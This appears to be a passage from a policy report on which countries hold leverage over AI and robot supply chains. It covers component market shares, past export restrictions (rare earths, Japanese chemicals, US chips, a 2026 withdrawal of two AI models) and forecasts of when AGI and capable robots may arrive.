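| Force sensors | China (Link-Touch) | A market share above 70% |
| Cameras and lidar | China (Orbbec, Hesai, RoboSense) | Orbbec's 3D cameras are in over 70% of Chinese service robots |
| Batteries | China (CATL, EVE Energy, Sunwoda) | Its lead in batteries generally |
| Onboard chips | United States (Nvidia) | The choices of most major Chinese humanoid makers |
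| AI model | United States | Analysts' grades and the origin of the main designs |
| Training data | No clear leader | No agreed unit of measurement |

A Chinese report by ZY&YR Innovation Hub graded countries on their overall competitiveness in key components, including motors, reducers, screws and sensors. Japan received an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C, though American companies received an A for computing, data processing, communication modules and robot hands. A single grade for so many parts is crude, and it doesn't measure how much each country sells. But Chinese analysts have no obvious reason to flatter Japan, so its A is fairly good evidence that Chinese robot makers still value Japanese parts.

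The percentages are more precise, but they cover less than they appear to. The 90 percent estimate for Schaeffler, THK and NSK excludes planetary roller screws, another type of screw that humanoids use in their limbs and the one in which the Chinese screw makers on the MERICS list specialise. It also combines a German company with two Japanese ones, so Japan's own share must be lower. Link-Touch's share above 70 percent is for sensors that measure force in six directions, and it is unclear from the list whether the market is China or the world. If it is China, the figure does not show that robot makers outside China need Link-Touch. Orbbec's share is for service robots, which include many machines without legs or hands.

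Chang and colleagues also report that China controls 63 percent of the key companies in the global supply chain for humanoid components. This is a share of companies, so a small maker of ordinary bearings may count as much as NSK. China's share of sales could be well above or below 63 percent.

China's strength in batteries, lidar and magnets comes largely from electric cars. Robots can use many of the same parts, and several Chinese carmakers now build robots themselves. XPeng's humanoid, Iron, uses sensors with software from the company's self-driving cars. A supplier that already makes parts for millions of cars can sell a robot maker a few thousand more very cheaply. A country without a large electric-car industry would find this hard to copy.

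The United States leads in models and onboard chips. Chinese technology companies such as Baidu and Alibaba are developing alternatives to Nvidia's hardware and software, but Nvidia sells both together and also offers its own robot model, GR00T. Chinese developers still look to American research for the main advances in robot models, but some of that research is public. A Chinese laboratory can study a published design such as Stanford's OpenVLA without buying anything from an American company, so a lead in research gives the United States less power over robot makers than a lead in chips.

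Nobody can meaningfully estimate each country's share of training data, because there is no common unit. A thousand hours of robots stacking boxes may be less useful than ten hours of a robot learning to connect cables. Large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate data for start-ups, which suggests that China is producing a lot of it, but the number of centres is a poor measure of how useful the data is.

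### China's share of industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the most widely used figures for finished robots. In *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), it reports that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 percent of the worldwide total. China now has around 2 million industrial robots in operation, about 4.5 times as many as Japan, which is second.

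The 54 percent is China's share of the world's purchases of new industrial robots. Chinese companies supplied 57 percent of the robots China installed in 2024, or about 170,000, up from 30 percent in 2020. Foreign companies supplied the other 125,000 or so. Multiplying 54 percent by 57 percent gives Chinese suppliers about 31 percent of the world's new industrial robots, before counting their exports.

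The rise from 30 to 57 percent is probably the most important of these numbers for Japan and Germany, because it shows how quickly buyers in the largest market turned to domestic suppliers. The shift was uneven, with Chinese companies supplying 85 percent of the robots in China's metal and machinery industry and 59 percent in electronics. Both figures are above the 57 percent average, so the Chinese share across the remaining industries, which include car making, must be lower.

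Production figures are much less reliable. The MERICS study gives China's 2025 output of industrial robots as 556,000 in one place and 773,074 in another. Both figures are more than three times the number that Chinese suppliers installed at home in 2024. Exports, a year's growth and foreign-owned factories in China explain some of the gap, but the statisticians were probably also counting different kinds of machine. Foreign ownership also makes it harder to assign robots to countries. KUKA is a German robot maker with a Chinese owner, so a robot it builds in China could reasonably count for either country.

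### Whether China ships 87 percent of humanoids

One figure in circulation puts China's share of humanoid shipments at about 87 percent. This is plausible given the MERICS study, in which Chang and colleagues report that China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 percent of the global total. That implies a world total of about 14,200. An 87 percent share would imply about 14,700, a difference of only 500 robots. With around 150 Chinese companies making humanoids, and others abroad, a count could easily be wrong by that much.

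Production, shipments and installations are different measures, but the study gives nearly the same figure for production and installations. It reports that China made 12,870 humanoids in 2025 and installed 12,800, "more than 80 percent" of the world's installations. If both figures were right and China imported none, only 70 of the humanoids made in China that year would have been exported or remained unsold. More likely, someone used a production figure for installations. It is safe to say that China made between 80 and 90 percent of the world's humanoids in 2025, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 87 percent.

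A share of units can also differ from a share of revenue. Unitree's G1 costs about €11,650, while Boston Dynamics' Atlas costs at least €120,000. If every Chinese humanoid sold for the price of a G1 and every foreign one for the price of an Atlas, a 90 percent share of units would give China only 47 percent of revenue. That is an extreme case. Chinese industrial humanoids cost closer to €50,000 on average, which would raise China's share of revenue to about 79 percent.

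The humanoid market is also tiny. In 2025 China made about one humanoid for every 23 industrial robots that Chinese factories installed in 2024, and most of the humanoids went to research laboratories, training centres and trials. So even a 90 percent share gives China little leverage yet.

### Japan's components and South Korea's memory chips

These figures support Japan's claim to be important in robot hardware more than its claim to be irreplaceable. Chinese analysts rate its components highest, and its companies still supply many of the best screws. But Japanese, European and other foreign robot makers together lost 27 percentage points of the Chinese market in four years. If the suppliers of special ball screws lost ground at the same rate, their 90 percent share would fall to 63 percent by the end of the decade. Precision parts may well take longer to copy than whole robots, but China's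 planners have put the ball screw on their priority list, and Japan cannot assume they will fail.

Japan is stronger in the materials and machines for making chips. The best-known example is ABF, a film that insulates the layers of tiny wiring connecting a processor to its circuit board. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, has more than 95 percent of the market. Every country that wants advanced AI chips needs the film, so Japan's position here does not depend on whether its own robots or AI models succeed.

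South Korea's main strength is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data very quickly. According to fsignal, an unsigned website whose figures are at best approximate, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung have about 57 and 22 percent of this market, or 79 percent together, and the American company Micron has 21 percent. SK Hynix and Samsung make the memory in South Korea, so the government has authority over both their head offices and their factories. Micron makes its high-bandwidth memory in Japan and packages it in Taiwan. In the Cambridge study's terms, this gives the United States a headquarters position and gives Japan and Taiwan territorial positions.

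Nvidia has depended on SK Hynix more than those market shares suggest. According to the same website, SK Hynix provides about 90 percent of Nvidia's supply, though the figure may be lower now because Samsung passed Nvidia's tests in September 2025. Until then, Samsung's 22 percent of the market gave Nvidia little alternative to SK Hynix.

High-bandwidth memory goes into data centres, where companies train and run large models, while the modules inside today's robots use ordinary, slower memory. South Korea's strongest position, in high-bandwidth memory, therefore gives it influence over AI development, including the training of robot models, but not over the assembly of robots. Its position in humanoid body parts is much weaker, and the government's own plan puts the share of key humanoid parts made in South Korea at 45 percent.

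*Mapping AI Exposure Across Global Markets*, by the index company MSCI, gives a more favourable picture. It ranks the United States first in robots, autonomous vehicles and industrial automation, with Germany and South Korea as strong challengers. China easily leads in numbers of robots, so MSCI is clearly measuring something else. Its scores are meant for investors comparing markets' exposure to AI business, and they do not show which country's parts a factory could least do without.

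Japan and South Korea both count factory data as an asset, but there is no comparable figure for it. The nearest substitute is the number of robots at work, because each could in principle record what it does. By that measure, China has far more potential data than Japan. Japan and South Korea would need to show that their data is better, for example because it comes from difficult work that few Chinese factories do. A developer could test this by training the same robot model with and without records from a South Korean shipyard, then trying both versions in a shipyard abroad.

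### What a market share leaves out

A supplier's market share doesn't show how quickly it can be replaced. Foreign companies had 70 percent of the Chinese market for industrial robots in 2020, but Chinese companies had taken much of that business by 2024. Ajinomoto's 95 percent share of ABF film, which is used in chip packaging, has been much more durable. James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*, puts China's self-sufficiency in the film below 5 percent and reports that domestic substitutes were still trying to qualify in August 2026. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film*, notes that such little-known materials can be as hard to replace as lithography machines or advanced processors.

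Shares by unit also don't show differences in quality. Chinese companies lead in cheap and mid-range industrial robots, but ABB and FANUC still dominate the high end. A factory that needs a robot to carry boxes can choose from many Chinese suppliers, but one that needs very precise assembly may have only a few choices, which the 57 percent average doesn't show. Losing sales may even have strengthened foreign makers' average position, if they kept the customers who would find it hardest to switch.

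Suppliers further down the chain are harder to allow for, because a buyer may not know who supplies its suppliers. The circuit boards in AI servers contain very thin glass cloth. According to Huxiu's *AI算力链，日本从头卡到尾* (2026), a Chinese note for investors, Toyota's loom business has more than 90 percent of the capacity for making the looms that weave it. New orders take 18 to 24 months, and the industry is short of about 4,000 looms, or two years of Toyota's output. Chinese looms can weave ordinary cloth about 0.2 millimetres thick, but AI servers need cloth between 0.025 and 0.06 millimetres. The note recommends buying shares in companies that benefit from the shortage, so its numbers may be exaggerated. If they are roughly right, a Chinese company would need to buy Japanese looms before it could make a replacement for Japanese glass cloth.

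Moving a factory does not necessarily remove dependence on China. *Internal Value Chains Remain Dependent on China Even as Multinationals Shift Production* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank ITIF, examines investments in the United States by Taiwan's Inventec, Japan's Resonac and South Korea's LS Cable & System. According to the study, many such deals relocate some production but leave companies dependent on China for the most valuable parts. Statistics on final assembly would still count these moves as gains for the United States. The Chinese government has explicitly allowed companies to spread production abroad as long as control of the key links stays in China.

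Trade statistics are similarly limited as evidence of who makes what for AI. The credit insurer Atradius finds that Asian economies have 65 percent of measured exports of "AI-enabling goods", but its list of the largest exporters includes Hong Kong and Singapore, which both re-export many goods made elsewhere. Atradius also acknowledges that many of these goods have uses outside AI, so the figures include network switches whether they go to AI data centres or hotels.

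Nobody knows which parts the robots of the 2030s will need. If designers replaced the screws in a robot's limbs with rotating joints, the German and Japanese lead in screws would matter less and a lead in reducers would matter more. Better hands would increase demand for very small motors. South Korea is funding a humanoid with a solid-state battery, and if solid-state batteries became standard, China's lead in today's lithium-ion batteries would be a weaker guide to who will supply robot batteries.

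The most successful robots may not look like people. The Chinese appliance maker Midea has deployed a humanoid with six arms at a washing-machine plant, and the IFR expects conventional industrial robots, which have fewer joints, to remain the backbone of fast, precise manufacturing. A government that built its strategy around parts for two-armed, two-legged robots would be betting that this design will succeed, as well as that its own suppliers will.

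## Cases in which governments restricted supply

Past restrictions give some idea of how much a country would lose if a supplier stopped selling, which market shares cannot show. The four cases that matter most for AI and robots are China's restrictions on rare earths, Japan's on chip-making chemicals, and the United States' on advanced chips and, in June 2026, on two AI models. China used rare earths in disputes with Japan and the United States, whereas Washington mainly wanted to keep a technology away from others rather than to win concessions.

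### Rare earths in 2010

China cut its yearly export quota for rare earths by 40 percent in 2010, from nearly 50,000 tonnes to about 30,000, according to *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025). That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coastguard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. Rare-earth shipments to Japan then stopped for a time. China demanded the captain's release but never announced an embargo, and scholars still disagree about whether officials ordered one.

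Japan released the captain within days of the first reports that rare earth shipments had stopped. China had also broken off high-level talks and detained four Japanese businessmen, so the halt in shipments may not have caused the release. If it contributed, it did so because Japan feared a shortage, since Japanese factories were very unlikely to have run short by then.

Japanese industry coped well with the actual shortage. *Market structure and economic sanctions* treats the embargo as a best case for sanctions, because Chinese producers dominated the market and Japan was a major customer. It finds that Japan still adjusted in time to avoid serious harm. Human Progress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how refineries switched to other catalysts and magnet makers used less rare earth material, while the Chinese government failed to police thousands of small miners.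 Prices spiked in 2011 and soon fell back.

The restrictions also helped some of China's competitors. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains* finds that they led foreign industries that use rare earths to develop new technology, which can leave those industries stronger. Japan helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company. In 2014, China lost a World Trade Organization case over its quotas. That year the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a study by Eugene Gholz, who concluded that China had far less leverage than many people believed.

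### Rare earths since 2025

China later regained its leverage, partly because low prices ruined some of the companies that had entered the market when rare earths were expensive. Molycorp, which had reopened America's main rare-earth mine, went bankrupt in 2015. China still refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

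Manufacturers had reduced their use of rare earths but still needed them. According to Akimitsu, they use nearly 30 percent less per unit than in 2010, but ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, have only about a tenth of the strength of neodymium magnets. A robot maker that switched to ferrite would need larger and heavier motors, a serious drawback in an arm that has to lift its own joints.

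In April 2025, days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, keep motor magnets working at high temperatures. Within two months, several carmakers had stopped production lines, and Ford had closed a plant in Chicago for about a week. Elon Musk said that the shortage had affected Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used in weapons.

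China's magnet makers also lost sales, with exports in May about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. The US government responded by buying a stake in MP Materials, which now owns Molycorp's old mine, and guaranteeing the company a minimum price.

In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, covering five more rare earths, some processing equipment and, for the first time, foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. China suspended them for a year the following month, after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea. In exchange, Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its own export controls to subsidiaries of sanctioned Chinese firms (FDD, *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control*, 2025). The United States also paused some tariffs and dropped a threatened 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods (Fortune, 2025).

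China had the clearest success among the four cases, and achieved it by suspending measures that had mostly not taken effect. The threat alone disrupted trade. According to Project Blue's *China to suspend rare earth export controls for one year*, uncertainty about the rules delayed shipments at ports, and even exporters with valid permits held back their goods.

China kept the April licences in force. It again allowed exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American civilian buyers but still banned them for American military users, according to the law firm Pillsbury. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of the October controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while it negotiated a trade deal with the United States. The short extension keeps pressure on Washington, but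 it also gives manufacturers a reason to pay for other sources.

### Japan's chip-making chemicals

In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals sold to South Korea: photoresist, a light-sensitive coating for printing circuits; hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, which goes into flexible screens. Exporters had been able to use general licences that lasted up to three years. They now needed a separate licence for each contract, and approval could take 90 days.

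South Korea saw Japan's export controls as punishment for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. Japanese officials denied this and cited weaknesses in South Korea's own export controls. They therefore never said publicly what action on the rulings would lead Japan to lift its controls.

The immediate harm was small. Samsung and SK Hynix drew on their stocks, Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist after about five weeks, and no major chip factory reported a stoppage. But the scare led the South Korean government to promise about 7.8 trillion won over seven years for research on materials, parts and equipment. Chipmakers also became more willing to test domestic chemicals, which they had little reason to try while Japanese supplies were reliable.

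South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride much faster than Japanese photoresist. Its imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020, as domestic companies expanded production. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell from about 93 percent in 2018 to 77 percent in 2022.

Even these figures overstate South Korea's independence. Its companies buy much of their raw hydrogen fluoride from China and purify it at home, so they exchanged some dependence on Japan for dependence on China. Some of the new photoresist came from a joint venture in Belgium controlled by JSR, a Japanese company. Trade statistics count that photoresist as Belgian, but in a worse dispute Tokyo could have pressured JSR's head office.

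Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers lost business with some of their most important customers, and a South Korean boycott cut Japan's beer exports to the country to almost nothing. In March 2023 South Korea announced that a domestic foundation would compensate the forced-labour plaintiffs, and Japan lifted the controls the same month. The controls probably had little to do with South Korea's decision. It came almost four years after they were imposed, under a new president who wanted closer security ties with Japan, and by then South Korea hardly needed Japanese hydrogen fluoride.

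### Advanced chips for China

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China to slow Chinese progress in AI and military computing, without offering to resume sales in return for anything. Over the next two years, it tightened the performance limits and extended the restrictions to more companies and chip-making tools. In April 2025, it also stopped sales of the H20, a processor that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

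There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban rather than money. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, so Clark had more reason than Liang to exaggerate their effect. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far too few to replace what China had been buying from Nvidia.

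Critics answer that Chinese companies have kept up despite the restrictions. The Cairo Review cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released in late 2024 and early 2025. V3 is weaker evidence than it appears, because DeepSeek trained it on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, which were legal to sell to China until late 2023. Its performance shows that Chinese engineers could use American chips well, but not that they could manage without them.

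More recent evidence is also mixed. By July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was good enough that South Korean officials mentioned it alongside Anthropic's Mythos as a standard for their own project, according to *South Korea weighs frontier AI project amid fears of tighter global controls* (Yoo, 2026). But in the British and American government tests that month, K3 was far less successful at hacking than the strongest closed models.

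A gap of some months after four years of controls does not show whether the controls worked. Without them, Chinese laboratories might have caught up, or they might have trailed by just as much for other reasons. The controls also took effect slowly, because processors bought before a ban keep working for years. Chinese companies obtained others through smugglers or rented them in foreign data centres.

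The evidence that the controls sped up domestic substitutes is stronger. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China again in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying them. The regulators would probably have welcomed the chips if they had expected to depend on Nvidia indefinitely. Chinese model developers were also adapting their software to domestic processors, although those processors still depend on foreign suppliers because their packaging needs Japanese insulating film. The controls probably slowed Chinese AI for several years while giving China's chip industry customers it would otherwise have struggled to win.

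American companies lost sales, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in one quarter after the H20 ban. The Cairo Review estimates the damage to the wider industry, including Samsung and SK Hynix, at hundreds of billions of dollars but gives no calculation. China also retaliated with its controls on minerals, which helped it win the suspension of the rule on subsidiaries. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

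### The withdrawal of two AI models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

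Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export under existing law. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover such remote access.

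The US government directed its demand at Anthropic rather than at another country. In its letter, the government warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a dangerous way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

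Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company later reported that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) also considers this kind of control ineffective once a capability has spread to other companies' models and open ones.

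The order led Anthropic to train a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and to promise government testers earlier access to future models. The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. At that point Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its American and foreign partners.

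Customers outside the United States also lost access. In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026) reports that Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency had joined Glasswing about ten days earlier but had not yet put Mythos to practical use. Anthropic's older models remained available. Few organisations could have come to depend on models that were three days old, but the same order a year after release could have done far more damage.

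Politicians still gave the episode great weight. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that four days after the order, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral. *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (Davies, 2026) reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, cited the episode to argue for sovereignty because "rules can change overnight". A German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling computing power with Britain, Canada and other middle powers.

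Many of these governments already wanted the measures they now said the order had made necessary. The European Commission had published its plan for technological sovereignty on 3 June, with an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade. Asia Business Daily's *Baek Kong-hoon* (the translated title misspells his name) reports that before the order, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had called for a Korean model on the level of Mythos.

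The June order may have influenced how much South Korea was willing to spend. The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* reports that in July domestic developers were receiving the equivalent of 500 to 735 processors, and Bae was still trying to persuade other ministries to pay for the roughly 10,000 he thought a Mythos-class model needed. In August Ha Jung-woo, the new head of AI policy, cited the order as a reason for South Korea to keep building frontier models, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). The 2027 budget included 4.7 trillion won for such a project.

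However, most of that money will buy American processors, which Washington could restrict with the same kind of letter. European cloud services can also cost up to 40 percent more than American ones, according to eWeek's *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions*. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the expense of a race.

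The US government has since continued to influence new releases. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this makes the government's framework for frontier models voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it would prevent companies from sharing them with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Allied governments therefore have little basis for judging how likely another cut-off is.

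### Comparing the cases

| Restriction | Demand | Target's loss | Substitutes | Restricting side's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths, 2010 | Release of a ship's captain | A price spike, mostly over by 2012 | Quick savings in use; new mines took years | Stronger foreign competitors and a lost trade case |
| Rare earths, since 2025 | Relief from American tariffs and export rules | Stopped car production and delays for robots | Few for the strongest magnets | Magnet sales; new state-backed rivals |
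| Chemicals to South Korea, 2019 | None stated | Little or no chip output | Hydrogen fluoride in one to two years; photoresist still mostly Japanese after three | Sales of chemicals and consumer goods |
| Chips to China, since 2022 | None at first | Probably slower AI development | Domestic chips, still too few and dependent on foreign materials | Nvidia's sales; Chinese retaliation |
| Two AI models, 2026 | Better safeguards from Anthropic | 19 days of access, longer for some Mythos users | Other models, immediately for most work | Allies' trust; access for American users |

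China's position in 2025 met all five conditions for leverage. It had few rivals in refining, and buyers could not soon replace the strongest magnets. Those magnets cost little compared with the cars that need them, so a stoppage hurt buyers more than sellers. The licences gave officials control over exporters, and the shortages that spring made China's October threat believable. In 2010 China had a similar market share but much less control over its miners, and its customers easily found ways to use less material.

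Japan had few competitors in photoresist and firm control over its exporters, but its threat to cut off supply was less credible because a real stoppage would have reduced the supply of memory chips to electronics makers everywhere, including in Japan. South Korea also could not be sure what would satisfy Tokyo. In the case of hydrogen fluoride, South Korea could replace Japanese supplies fairly quickly.

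When the American chip controls on China began, there were few suppliers, replacing them was slow, and China stood to lose more than the sellers did, though smuggling weakened the American government's control over supply. But China could not end the restrictions by changing its behaviour, so at first they gave Washington little influence over Chinese decisions. They gave it leverage only when American officials were willing to relax them.

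The US government had almost complete control over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since it could make a company withdraw a product within hours. However, users could quickly replace the models unless they needed the very best cyber capabilities, and the withdrawal also hurt American customers. Washington asked foreign governments for nothing, so the episode does not show that cutting off a model could win a concession.

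Japan lost most of its leverage in hydrogen fluoride within two years of restricting supply, but China regained its leverage in rare earths because falling prices drove out new suppliers. A country that wants lasting protection may therefore have to support a more expensive source even in years when nobody is threatening its supply. An advantage in AI models can disappear in months and return with the next release. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

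Four cases are too few to show how often restrictions succeed. All of them involved large economies, and other pressures affected the results. All four also became public. If a government gives in to a private warning, there may be no restriction to study. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 without any export order, and the public learned why because the company chose to explain. The economist Cristina Caffarra claims that the European Commission weakened its rules on buying European technology under pressure from Washington, which outsiders would find hard to confirm. Public cases can also make leverage look stronger than it is, because a company that quietly replaces a risky supplier may prevent a threat that would have failed.

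## Forecasts and trials: when AGI and capable robots might arrive

The timing of AGI and capable robots partly determines how much leverage a country gets from its place in the supply chain, and for how long. A lead in robot parts will matter more once factories buy robots by the million, and a second-rank AI model may lose most of its value when a much better one appears. AGI forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Fewer forecasts exist for robots, and some of the best-known dates are government targets.

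### Dates for AGI

Money Today, reporting on the South Korean science ministry's August 2026 meeting on AGI, wrote that industry experts expect AGI in the early to mid-2030s. It did not name the experts, and nothing suggests that the ministry has adopted their date for planning. Their estimate would have been fairly conventional at the start of the year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found central estimates in the 2030s both in prediction markets and in models that extrapolate from growth in computing power and investment.

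AI researchers have tended to give later dates in surveys. In a large 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, according to Sarma and colleagues. In the newest large survey, of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd writes that AI already seems to have solved one, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

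The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a smaller but more recent source. In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of predicting world events. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

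The panel's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. People often quote the 2050 figure without that condition. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and a 40 percent chance by 2050, so the experts' overall chance probably reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median date of 2047.

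The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This means an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

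Two other forecasts give similar dates. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its own date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that Benaich gave no definition, so nobody will be able to judge the prediction right or wrong. Benaich grades his own forecasts each year. Of the previous year's ten, he judged two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

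| Forecaster | What is supposed to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | 2047 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI better than most top professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050 (experts' median, if before 2100) |
| Industry experts cited by Money Today, August 2026 | AGI, with no agreed definition | Early to mid-2030s |
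| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 |

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. The 2023 survey produced a date of 2047 for machines better than humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the 69-year gap to deployment, since employers have to adopt a technology before it automates anything. But adoption seems unlikely to take that long if machines outperform staff at everything, so the wording probably influenced many respondents too. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about a single definition in different ways can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

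They recommend distinguishing three events: the first time a system with some capability exists, its widespread use, and a measurable change in society. The AI Futures Project forecasts the first, inside a company that may not release the system. A labour ministry needs a date for the second or third. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, who makes this point about armies. She says that having a superintelligent computer for military work does not mean an army can fit it into strategic documents it has compiled over 20 years.

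AI research is also a narrower target than all non-physical work. A system could replace the best AI researchers and still be worse than a good solicitor or accountant, so a forecast of 2027 for AI research is compatible with a much later date for all non-physical work.

Different definitions cannot explain the whole gap, however. The AI Futures Project's second milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, requires at least as much capability as the panel's AGI. The panel's definition also requires the system to be on sale, not cost too much and convince most of the panel. These conditions could easily add a few years, but they cannot explain the difference between even odds before 2028 and one chance in five by 2039.

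The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether AI will speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 percent and superforecasters 8 percent. The superforecasters' figure apparently rose to 18 percent assuming AI had become better than human researchers at month-long projects. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether AI will get that far, and less about what would follow if it did.

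Expectations also vary with where researchers work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Those companies' employees are worth listening to because they see unreleased systems, but they also have shares, colleagues and careers that depend on the technology doing well, which could bias their views.

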